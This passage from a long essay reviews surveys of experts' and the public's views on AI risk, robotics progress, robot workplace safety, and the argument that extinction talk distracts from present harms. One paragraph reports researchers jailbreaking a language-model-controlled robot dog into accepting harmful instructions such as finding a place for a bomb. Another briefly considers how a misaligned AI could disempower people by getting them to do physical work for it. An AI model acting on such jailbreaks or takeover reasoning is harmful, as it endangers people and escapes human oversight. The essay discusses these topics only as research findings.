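This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats ESPAI's median of 5% as a measurement, but it applies equally to people who are sure the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid it by giving no probabilities, and they describe their essay as an account of the median outcome. Their conflict with ESPAI is therefore smaller than it looks, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can agree with them about the median. The disagreement is about how much weight to give the other outcomes.

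Optimistic predictions about AI are speculative too. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the social scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi criticise writers who treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that will remove the faults of human institutions and leave only progress. Anyone who dismisses warnings of extinction because no one can know the distant future should also dismiss promises that AI will end poverty.

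The charge of speculation matters for policy because some measures would reduce one danger and worsen another. Restricting the most powerful AI to a few companies might make a superintelligence easier to contain, but it would also increase those companies' power and keep useful tools from people who defend computer networks. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions. Calling AI a normal technology is no reason to leave it unregulated, since normal technologies such as cars are regulated too. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against harms from today's AI, such as misinformation, deepfakes and job losses.

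### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues present their survey as evidence that AI researchers also see AI as a normal technology. They picked 99,516 people at random from 165,226 who had posted papers on AI and related subjects to the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and sent each an email and two reminders. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the questionnaire and 5,318 completed it. The analysis covers 4,260 people.

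Of these, 71% had a PhD and 81% were men. They worked in 92 countries, led by the United States with 25%, Britain with 11% and China with 8%. The questionnaire was available only in English, which may be one reason China's share was so low.

The team received 3,718 answers to its open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Software for finding topics in text didn't help, so the researchers sorted the answers by hand. One of them sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, and after discussion the team settled on 51 for the full set. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

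| Category | What the team put in it | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | Fewer jobs for people | 7.1% |
| Public understanding | Non-experts who misunderstand AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | Exaggerated claims | 5.1% |
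| Bias | Unfair results | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | Control of AI by a few | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Nothing | No worries about AI | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

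The table leaves out 37 of the smaller or vaguer categories. Existential risk came 16th in the full list, behind hype and the public's misunderstanding of AI. No single worry dominated, since even malicious use appeared in only about one answer in nine. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. One respondent did not fear a rogue superintelligent machine, but did fear how people use far more "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

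About 8% of women named bias, compared with 4% of men. Researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to name hype and jobs, and almost none of them mentioned harm to the environment. Karanam reports that about the same share of company and university researchers named existential risk. If company researchers were privately much more alarmed than academics, one might expect a larger share of them to name it. But the survey's company category includes far more than the handful of companies that build the most advanced systems.

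### How much the 3% leaves out

Adding the related categories of "alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" to existential risk raises the share from 3.4% to at most 10.4%. The true figure may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories. For example, an answer saying that AGI with the wrong goals will wipe everyone out could count three times.

The shares in the full list add up to about 137%, so the team put the average answer into about 1.4 categories. The four kinds of bad use show roughly how much double counting inflates a total. Their shares add up to 26.8%, but a little under 25% of answers fell into at least one of them. If the four categories about advanced AI and control overlap to the same degree, they cover between 9% and 10% of answers. They may well overlap more, because their subjects are closer together. A fifth category, "safety", held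 another 1.6%, and the team's example was a worry that AGI is coming before people are ready. Including it would raise the upper limit to 12%.

Some of these answers, however, have little to do with extinction. The example for "alignment and control" is about increasingly important decisions made with AI that may not share our interests, which could describe a bank deciding on loans. The example for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which sounds more like interest than worry. A reasonable reading is that between 3% and 10% of researchers worried most about AI escaping human control, and about nine in ten worried most about something else. Karanam writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

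Merging four categories would put fear of losing control at 10%, about as common as the worry at the top of the table. The comparison is uneven, though, because the top worry is a single category. Merging malicious use with misuse would give up to 20.5%. Existential risk's 16th place therefore depends on how finely the team divided each subject.

The more familiar categories may also contain some extreme fears. Karanam notes that few people who named misuse said what kind they had in mind. Someone who wrote only that bad people will use AI might have been thinking of fake invoices or an engineered pandemic, and the team could not have known which. The results therefore reveal little about the severity of the harms researchers fear. They do suggest that researchers more often imagine a person doing harm with AI than an AI system doing harm on its own.

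The question also sets no time limit. In the mid-2010s, Daniel Faggella's website TechEmergence asked AI researchers for the most likely AI risk over the next 20 years and over the next 100. The shares Faggella gives in *Just how scary is Artificial Intelligence?* imply 33 respondents. For the next 20 years, 12 named automation and the economy, and six saw no risk. Faggella calls the 12 a majority, though they were 36%. For the next 100 years, nine named mismanagement of AI by humans, the most common answer, and only seven named automation and the economy. With so few respondents, a difference of two or three could be chance. Still, the poll shows why a question about the greatest worry is hard to interpret if it sets no time limit, since a respondent may answer differently depending on whether she is thinking of her own career or her grandchildren's lives.

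O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI systems as normal technology rather than as potential superintelligence. The answers fit that conclusion, but they also fit a more cautious one, that researchers see today's AI as an ordinary technology with ordinary faults. The same researchers may expect the AI of 2045 to be a different kind of technology.

### Researchers, the public and the balance of benefits and risks

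The London survey gives stronger evidence about researchers' general attitude to AI. Only 9% thought that its risks outweigh its benefits, while 87% thought that the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the corresponding shares were 28% and 57%. More of the public gave neither answer, but among respondents who did give one, about 33% of the public still thought that the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with about 9% of researchers.

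The difference was even larger when the surveys asked about specific benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But when they picked harms from a list, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

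The researchers came from all over the world and answered a year later than the British public, so small differences between the two groups' answers mean little. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in Britain did not differ much from the rest on any major issue. The differences in location and timing alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between under 1% and 36%.

People can also expect AI to do more good than harm overall and still fear the worst case, as the answers of many optimists in the 2023 ESPAI showed. The 87% and the 5% therefore don't conflict, because they answer different questions.

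Researchers' optimism does not make them hostile to rules. Only a quarter of the London respondents thought that companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65% wanted either explicit permission or a way to opt out. Researchers in industry were almost as likely as academics to want explicit permission (43% against 47%). Two thirds of all respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. A majority also thought that the technology industry has too much influence over the priorities of AI research, even though the field depends heavily on the industry's money.

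One weakness of the 87% is that it combines people who see a balance with people who see a clear net benefit. Researchers who see a balance might also expect either little risk and little benefit or a great deal of both. In a 2025 study that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard addressed this by using a statistical method to sort 2,352 AI scientists into groups with similar patterns of answers about risks and benefits. *Whose AI?*, an earlier paper by Bao, Nicole Krause and others, took a similar approach to the American public, based on 2,700 people.

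| Group in the 2025 study | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Twice as many scientists were ambivalent as positive. The typical AI scientist is therefore more optimistic than the typical member of the public, but not because she thinks the technology is safe. This describes the field better than "experts fear AI" or "experts love AI", and suggests that many of the 87% in the London survey may also have had serious risks in mind.

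In the 2025 Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues compared the views of the public and 1,013 AI experts in the United States. The experts were far more positive about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs. Both groups largely expected AI to threaten the jobs of cashiers, journalists and factory workers, but their views on truck drivers differed widely. Both also wanted more personal control over AI and worried that governments would regulate it too loosely. Male experts were more optimistic than female ones.

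More recently, Petrova (2026) reported in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that technical experts again gave more weight to AI's benefits, and less to its hazards, than other people did.

Experts may be more hopeful because they know more about what AI can do for people, or because hopeful people are more likely to enter the field. Either way, their agreement with the public about the harms is more informative than their disagreement about the benefits, because experts have some reason to understate the harms.

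### Does a distant date mean there is no danger?

Some sceptics argue that the most frightening systems are too far away to worry about. Etzioni tried to show in 2016 that leading researchers agreed. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it has honoured for long records of important work. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the questionnaire quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked only when "we will achieve" it.

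Of the 80 Fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had never asked whether AI was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as unworried. They argued that, by the same logic, governments could ignore the worst effects of climate change because these are decades away.

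They were right about what the poll can show, because the only answer that rules out danger from superintelligence is "never". Only 20 of the 80 Fellows gave that answer, and even they might have feared what less capable systems could do. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* also calls the question ambiguous, since it doesn't say how sure of the date respondents should be. If the Fellows named the date by which they were 90% sure of superintelligence, their answers are similar to those in Müller and Bostrom's poll, which Etzioni had hoped to refute.

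Dafoe and Russell slightly overreached in citing that poll as support. They reported that more than half of the most-cited AI researchers in the poll saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. That 15% covers outcomes that are only bad on balance, such as lasting mass unemployment. The same group's average estimate for an existential catastrophe alone was 8%.

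Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions leave out what AI could do to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that an engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down has not forgotten that it produces cheap electricity, which is one reason to prevent a meltdown.

A distant date still matters for priorities. It leaves more time for research, and work done too early may be wasted if future systems are nothing like today's. But the date may be wrong. Dafoe and Russell recall that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that a confident expert can fail to foresee an imminent breakthrough, but not that experts usually expect breakthroughs too late.

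In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still argued that claims about AI risk should rest on data. He said time would tell on the remaining disagreements, and the 25-year threshold he used falls in 2041.

#### The AAAI survey of 2025

Nine years later, the same association surveyed its wider community for a report on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents, of whom about 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in universities and 53% were in North America. According to TechSpot, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches with more computing power and data was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

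The respondents were a mixed group of volunteers who could skip topics. For instance, slightly over 55% answered the report's specific questions about reasoning, so the 76% may also be a share of only some of the 475 respondents. They answered no later than early 2025, so "current approaches" meant the approaches of that time.

Even taken at face value, the result implies only that one route to AGI probably won't work, not that AGI is impossible or would be safe. Researchers who think a new method is necessary may also expect someone to find it soon, since companies are spending enormous sums on the search. Russell contributed to the report, and TechSpot quotes him criticising the "vast investments in scaling". He doubts that scaling will lead to AGI, but he also thinks that AGI built by some other method could be catastrophic.

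The association also asked about priorities, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% preferred designing AI systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to pursuing AGI directly, which 23% favoured. Few people want AI with an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, so the first option is hard to turn down, and it is more surprising that almost a quarter chose the second. The 77% could include both people who think AGI is a fantasy that wastes money and people who think it could kill everyone.

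## What robotics specialists say about robots

A robot can injure someone directly. An industrial arm that moves at the wrong moment can crush someone beside it, whereas bad medical advice from a chatbot usually does harm only if a person follows it. Robotics specialists have therefore worked for decades on physical safety, including fences, emergency stops and limits on speed and force.

Robots' ability to handle objects has improved more slowly than software. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that robots can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a human, but still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. Running depends mostly on the robot's own body, which engineers know in detail, while manual work involves objects that bend, slip and break.

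Part of the problem is a shortage of data. Developers trained language models on text that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable store of data on physical touch, such as how hard a hand presses on a tomato. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), how fast the field advances will depend on high-quality training data and on how well engineers combine it with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Roboticists disagree about how much they can achieve with data. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a debate on whether the field's future lies in code or in data, in which Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued that robots need large-scale machine learning to work reliably in the real world.

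### Who has asked roboticists

Robotics seems to have no equivalent of ESPAI, and nobody appears to have asked thousands of roboticists how likely robots, or the AI systems that control them, are to cause human extinction. Most evidence about roboticists' views comes from questions about jobs, industry surveys, and predictions published by individual specialists.

LEAP held a round on robotics before its spring 2026 survey, but few of its panelists are likely to build robots. The Forecasting Research Institute describes them as AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. The spring question about AGI did not cover robots, because the institute's definition includes only mainly non-physical occupations. A panelist could expect AGI of that kind in 2030 and still expect people to be cleaning hotel rooms in 2060.

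Newspapers also report AI specialists' opinions about robots as expert predictions. The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023) gives AI experts' prediction that robots would be able to do 39% of domestic work by 2033. The figure is an average over 17 tasks, including shopping, cleaning and cooking.

The design firm StudioRed polled more than 200 product developers and industrial designers, and 53.7% thought that within five years robots would be able to adapt to new tasks without constant human control (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). A design firm's poll of its own industry is weak evidence, and a robot that can adapt to new tasks may still be too expensive or dangerous to use.

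### Walsh's survey of jobs at risk

In early 2017, Toby Walsh asked roboticists and AI researchers the same questions. The 101 roboticists were authors at a leading robotics conference or Fellows of the robotics society of the IEEE, an engineering association. He compared them with 200 authors from two AI conferences and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news website. The results about jobs include only 473 of those readers.

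Respondents saw a list of 70 occupations and said which were at risk of automation in the next two decades. The list came from a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that 47% of American employment was at risk. A small group of economists and machine-learning researchers had marked 37 of the 70 occupations as at risk, and Frey and Osborne used those labels to train a program that classified 702 occupations. If the group marked too many occupations as at risk, the 47% estimate is probably too high.

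| | Robotics experts | AI experts | Website readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations at risk, out of 70 (mean) | 29.0 | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI (median) | 2033 | 2035 | 2026 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI (median) | 2065 | 2061 | 2039 |
| Year with a 90% chance of HLMI (median) | 2118 | 2109 | 2060 |

Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI.

The roboticists named about two fewer occupations than the AI researchers, a difference that Walsh found was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). If the two fields held the same views on average, samples of this size would still differ by at least this much about one time in ten. The results are compatible with no difference, but also with roboticists typically naming four or five fewer occupations, so they don't prove that the two fields agree.

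Both groups of experts were clearly more cautious than the website readers, but the readers were an unusual group. They came to the survey from an article that reported AI's victory over top poker players and introduced Frey and Osborne's study. Their median answer was 37 occupations, exactly the number in that study, so the article may have influenced them. Readers of the site are also better educated and richer than most people. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* concludes that society may have more time to prepare for automation than the public fears, but this conclusion is fair only if these readers resemble the public.

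The dates 2118 and 2109 are less precise than they look, because respondents could choose only years up to 2100, "after 2100" or "never". Any exact year beyond 2100 depends on an assumption about what people meant by "after 2100".

The figure of 29 out of 70 is a share of occupations, so it also does not mean that roboticists expected 41% of jobs to disappear. Some occupations employ far more people than others, and Frey and Osborne chose these 70 because they could classify them with confidence. An occupation at risk of automation may still survive because customers prefer a person or because the machine costs too much.

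### Robots and employment

In an earlier and larger survey, Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked whether AI applications and robotic devices would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. They questioned "internet experts and highly engaged netizens" between November 2013 and January 2014, according to Elon University's *The 2014 Survey* (2014). Nearly 1,900 people responded, according to the university's *Elon and Pew Research release report on the future of artificial intelligence*.

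Almost all respondents to a Pew Research Center survey expected AI and robotics to make huge advances, but they were evenly split on how this would affect employment. The optimists' most common argument was that earlier technologies had created as many jobs as they had displaced. JP Rangaswami, chief scientist at Salesforce, expected AI and robotics to affect farming and manufacturing heavily and to transform knowledge work, but to have less effect on services (Pew Research Center (2014)).

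These respondents were people interested in the internet, and probably few were roboticists. Even roboticists would have had no special advantage on half of the question, because the number of jobs a robot creates depends on prices, wages and what customers do with the money they save.

The same difficulty affects a more recent vote by people who do work on robots. At a 2025 robotics conference in China, about 3,000 people attended a debate on whether humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. Before the debate, 80% voted no, and afterwards 90% did. According to Goldberg, one speaker, Andra Keay, changed people's minds by pointing out that the US unemployment rate had stayed roughly constant through the arrival of cars, computers and mobile phones.

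Because Keay's argument is about economies rather than robots, a person could accept it, vote no, and still expect humanoids to do most physical work by 2050, as long as people found other things to do. The 90% is therefore a poor measure of how many roboticists think the machines will remain incapable of such work. The first vote is a somewhat better measure, though some of the 80% may already have been thinking about economics.

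Nautilus's interviewer asked whether the attendees might share a blind spot, since their careers depend on people taking robotics seriously, but without so much hype that it causes a backlash. Goldberg replied that they know the limitations because they work with the machines. They probably have a financial interest in optimism about robots, since investors would pay a great deal for one that can replace a worker, and this makes their scepticism more credible.

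The speakers were less united than the audience. According to Gestión's *¿Pueden los robots humanoides reemplazar a los humanos para 2050?*, a Peruvian report on the debate, most speakers agreed that robots need significant research before they can match human hands at fine work. Some thought humanoids would make people more productive, while others expected robots eventually to take over most labour and free people for more meaningful activities.

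Executives disagree too. At a panel in China in March 2026, covered in CNA's *When will humanoid robots go mainstream?*, Daxiao Robotics chairman Wang Xiaogang said a breakthrough to mass adoption could come in as little as two years. Shao Hao, of the phone maker Vivo's robotics lab, thought it could take closer to ten because robots need so much cheap training data. Both estimates fall far earlier than 2050, but humanoids could become common household appliances long before they replace most workers.

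Even if robots suddenly became much more capable, companies would still have to build them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out that robots are physical objects and can't be copied like software. A company that trained a perfect robot plumber would still need factories, motors and gears before it could replace a million plumbers.

### Rodney Brooks's predictions

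Rodney Brooks has made the most detailed public case that robots will develop slowly. He has worked in AI and robotics since 1976, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, most of them giving the earliest year in which something could happen, and promised to review them every year until 2050.

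| What the robot can do | Earliest year | Brooks's assessment in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give older people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Carry a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door, in regular use | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Find its way around almost any American home | 2026 in a lab, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | No lab demonstration |
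| Use dexterous hands that are generally available | 2030 | Still open |
| Seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Still open |

He declared the first two predictions correct 18 months early, because he saw no chance that either robot would be in use by the end of 2027.

In 2025 Brooks added predictions for the decade to January 2036. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, he expects the dexterity of humanoids in practical use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond that date (Brooks, 2026). He also thinks that walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to be close to people unless engineers invent new types of mechanical systems. One problem is that if a worker cuts the power to a two-legged robot in an emergency, it falls over, possibly on top of her, whereas a wheeled robot just stops.

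Brooks bases these predictions on a theory about why people expect too much too soon. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he says that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype about it can spread within months. Even software then typically needs 20 years or more to come into wide use, and a technology reshapes the economy only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. His example is the driverless car. He first heard a talk about one driving on a German motorway in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

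This is much like Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about electricity, and it is a good reason to doubt predictions of mass unemployment in three years that are based on seeing a robot fold a shirt. But old technologies may be a poor guide to how fast a new one spreads. Brooks admits that he did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its rocket launches, which grew by 38% a year for eight years.

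Brooks's record is also less impressive than his number of correct predictions suggests. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" fails only if it happens sooner, so someone who predicted this about everything would do well in any decade of slow progress. Brooks also judges his own predictions, and when a technology appears to arrive early, he can reply that it isn't what companies promised. He says this about Waymo's taxis because people still instruct the cars remotely when they get stuck. The objection is reasonable, but another judge might have counted the taxis as driverless. However, he loosened his definition to his own disadvantage when he agreed to count such services towards a prediction about 50 American cities.

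He also has a commercial interest, since his current company, Robust AI, makes warehouse robots that humanoids could compete with. Still, he published his claims with dates and reports on them each year, which few of the people who promise household robots have done.

If Brooks is right, manual workers will have more time to adapt to robots than many people fear. But slow progress also worries him. He had hoped that governments would fund research into robots for elderly care, and he now warns that, for lack of capable robots, most people aged between 40 and 65 may have nobody to look after them at the end of their lives.

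### Injuries at work

Factory robots have killed few people. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched federal records of workplace deaths and identified 41 that involved robots between 1992 and 2017. That is fewer than two a year, out of about 5,000 annual US deaths from injuries at work. In most cases, a robot fixed in place struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance.

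These figures mostly describe earlier robots, which stood behind fences that kept people away. Maintenance is dangerous partly because the worker has to go inside the fence. Layne's count also excludes nonfatal injuries, and it ends before companies began serious testing of humanoids.

Companies now want robots to share space with people. In winter 2024, Fraunhofer IPA, a German manufacturing research institute, questioned 203 industry experts across Europe about three kinds of robot: stationary arms designed to work beside people, similar arms on a mobile base, and humanoids. The experts came from companies that use, install or make robots, so they know how robots behave in factories. Of those who named their industry, only a few worked in research.

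Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025) reports that safety was the leading concern for all three kinds of robot, named by at least 41% of respondents. It also reports that 71% were already using or testing stationary collaborative arms, although that figure comes from a question about how likely their facility was to invest in the next two years.

A company that installs a robot in the European Union must by law assess the robot's risks. An engineer lists the ways the machine could hurt someone, judges how likely and how serious each is, and adds protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. A fence simplifies much of this, because the robot can stop whenever anyone opens the gate. If there is no fence, the engineer has to consider where people might put their hands, what mistakes they might make and which tool the robot will hold, because an otherwise harmless padded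 arm is dangerous when it holds a knife.

Experts the institute interviewed said that complying with safety rules can take more than 20% of the engineering work on such projects at large companies. Among 50 respondents who answered a question about risk assessment, 72% complained of poor tools or data and 60% of a shortage of expertise. Of the participants with experience of risk assessment, 53% thought current safety technology was inadequate for robots without fences.

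On humanoids, 54% of respondents saw additional safety challenges, 33% weren't sure how to integrate them safely, and 13% thought they could do so without additional challenges. Only 97 people appear to have answered this question, so the confident group is about 13 people. Fraunhofer IPA combines the first two groups and reports that 87% are unsure or see additional challenges. That is accurate, but it groups engineers who may know exactly how to solve the challenges they see with others who may never have thought about humanoids. Elsewhere the institute says that 83% are unsure how to deploy humanoids safely, which is hard to reconcile with the 33%.

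Many of the same experts hope that AI will make robots safer. Of 64 who answered, 59% saw high potential in AI that warns of risks in real time. In written answers, more than one in five wanted sensors that use AI to tell people from objects. A robot that slows down only for people can work faster the rest of the time, but it may hit someone if the software mistakes them for an object. Fraunhofer IPA does research on robot safety for industry, so it has some interest in finding demand for better tools, but the engineers' complaints are specific enough to be believable.

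### Weapons and robots with capable AI

Roboticists and AI researchers have expressed their gravest concerns about robots built to kill. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. They argued that such weapons would be feasible within years and, unlike nuclear weapons, would not require expensive or scarce materials. They expected that once one major power developed the weapons, others would follow, and that terrorists and dictators would get them through the black market. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

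In August 2017, a few months after his jobs survey, Walsh released a second letter, signed by 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries. They warned the United Nations of a "third revolution in warfare" and asked governments to find a way to protect people from it.

Like the open letters about extinction, these letters don't show how many specialists disagreed. They do show that doubts about household robots are little reason to worry less about weapons. A robot that helps an old man out of bed needs gentle, reliable hands and must almost never fail. A small armed drone only has to fly, recognise a target and explode, and an attacker may not care if a third of his drones miss. Someone could accept all of Brooks's predictions and still expect autonomous weapons to kill large numbers of people before 2036.

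More general AI creates a further danger, because it lets people control robots in ordinary language. In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues tested whether the tricks that make chatbots ignore their safety training also work on robots controlled by a language model. They got a commercial robot dog to accept harmful instructions, such as finding a place to put a bomb. A robot may physically carry out a harmful request that a chatbot could only answer in text. *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action*, a 2025 paper by Jared Perlo, Robey and others, argues that rules for industrial robots and driverless cars don't cover all the dangers from AI that acts in the physical world. The dangers it lists include physical attacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption.

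Robots also matter to the argument that people could lose control of AI permanently. To operate without people, an AI system would need some way to repair power stations, mine metals and make computer chips. If robots' hands stay as clumsy as Brooks expects, it would depend on human workers for all of this until at least the late 2030s. This dependence would be a serious obstacle to human extinction but a weaker one to disempowerment, since a system with enough money or influence could get people to do the work.

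## Whether extreme risks and present harms compete for attention

A government has only so many officials who understand AI, and a research funder has only so much money. If work on extinction risk takes up both, people who lose their savings to a faked voice or a job to biased software may get no help. Some researchers therefore consider warnings of extinction harmful as well as mistaken. Others reply that extreme risks and present harms share causes and should be considered together.

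### The distraction argument

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Nature published the editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries race to develop it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also objected that executives and technologists come to dominate the debate while other people have no say. They quoted Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, as saying that letters by industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes the editors' proposal to invite researchers who study AI's harms, and representatives of the communities at risk, to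 events such as Britain's then-upcoming AI summit.

A month earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the University of Oxford, had also urged people to concentrate on today's problems. They argue in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that attention to "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to people whom AI already affects. One of their examples is the water used to cool data centres, which one estimate puts at 360,000 gallons a day for a medium-sized centre. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interviewed specialist suggests that thought experiments about AGI get attention because they are vivid and easy to discuss, which doesn't make them the greatest risk.

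The argument has two versions. The first is about attention and assumes that people who think about extinction will think less about bias or fraud. The second is about power. Even if readers worried equally about extinction and present harms, companies could still profit from the impression that their product is immensely capable, and their executives could still be included when decisions are made. Evidence against the first version therefore does not refute the second.

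The claim that fear of extinction weakens regulation is surprising, because governments usually regulate dangerous things more strictly. An executive who says his product might kill everyone gives officials a reason to require a license for it. The editors' reasoning is more plausible if officials mainly fear that another country will build such a system first, since they may then see any rule as a handicap. Warnings of extinction can encourage officials either to regulate more strictly or to resist regulation.

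*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. For example, talk of extinction might have increased investment in AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investors and the resulting rush made more people worry about extinction. This explanation fits the order of events in 2022 and 2023, but it fits the longer history less well because the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had given the dangers of advanced AI as a reason for starting their companies. Even if fear did bring in money, that wouldn't show that present harms get less attention. More investment means more products that can harm people, but it may also mean more journalists and regulators looking for the harm.

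*Nature and the machines* accuses the journal *Nature* of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. The size of the possible loss is a good reason not to stop talking about extinction altogether, but it doesn't settle how much effort to devote to the risk. The editors could answer that wasted effort hurts the people AI is already harming.

The editors also warned that an arms race in military AI was already increasing the risk of a catastrophic conflict, which they called "doomsday, perhaps". They objected mostly to one kind of doomsday scenario, in which the AI itself threatens humanity.

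### What happens when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested the argument as it applies to attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

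Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

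If extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the differences.

| Rating of present harms | First measurement | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six differences suggests distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it disappeared in the third experiment. That experiment's margin of error allows for a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but not 0.42. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

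In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which suggests that a ten-point scale is too narrow to show how much worse extinction would be.

The experiments are large, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, but reading five headlines is much weaker exposure than following the news for a year. Participants answered straight after reading, so the results can't show whether a month of alarming stories would draw attention away from other subjects. They also rated each danger separately, so they could rate them all highly. A closer test would have people divide a fixed budget between tackling deepfakes and preventing runaway AI. And because the control group read nothing, the small rises in concern about present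 harms could come from reading anything alarming about AI.

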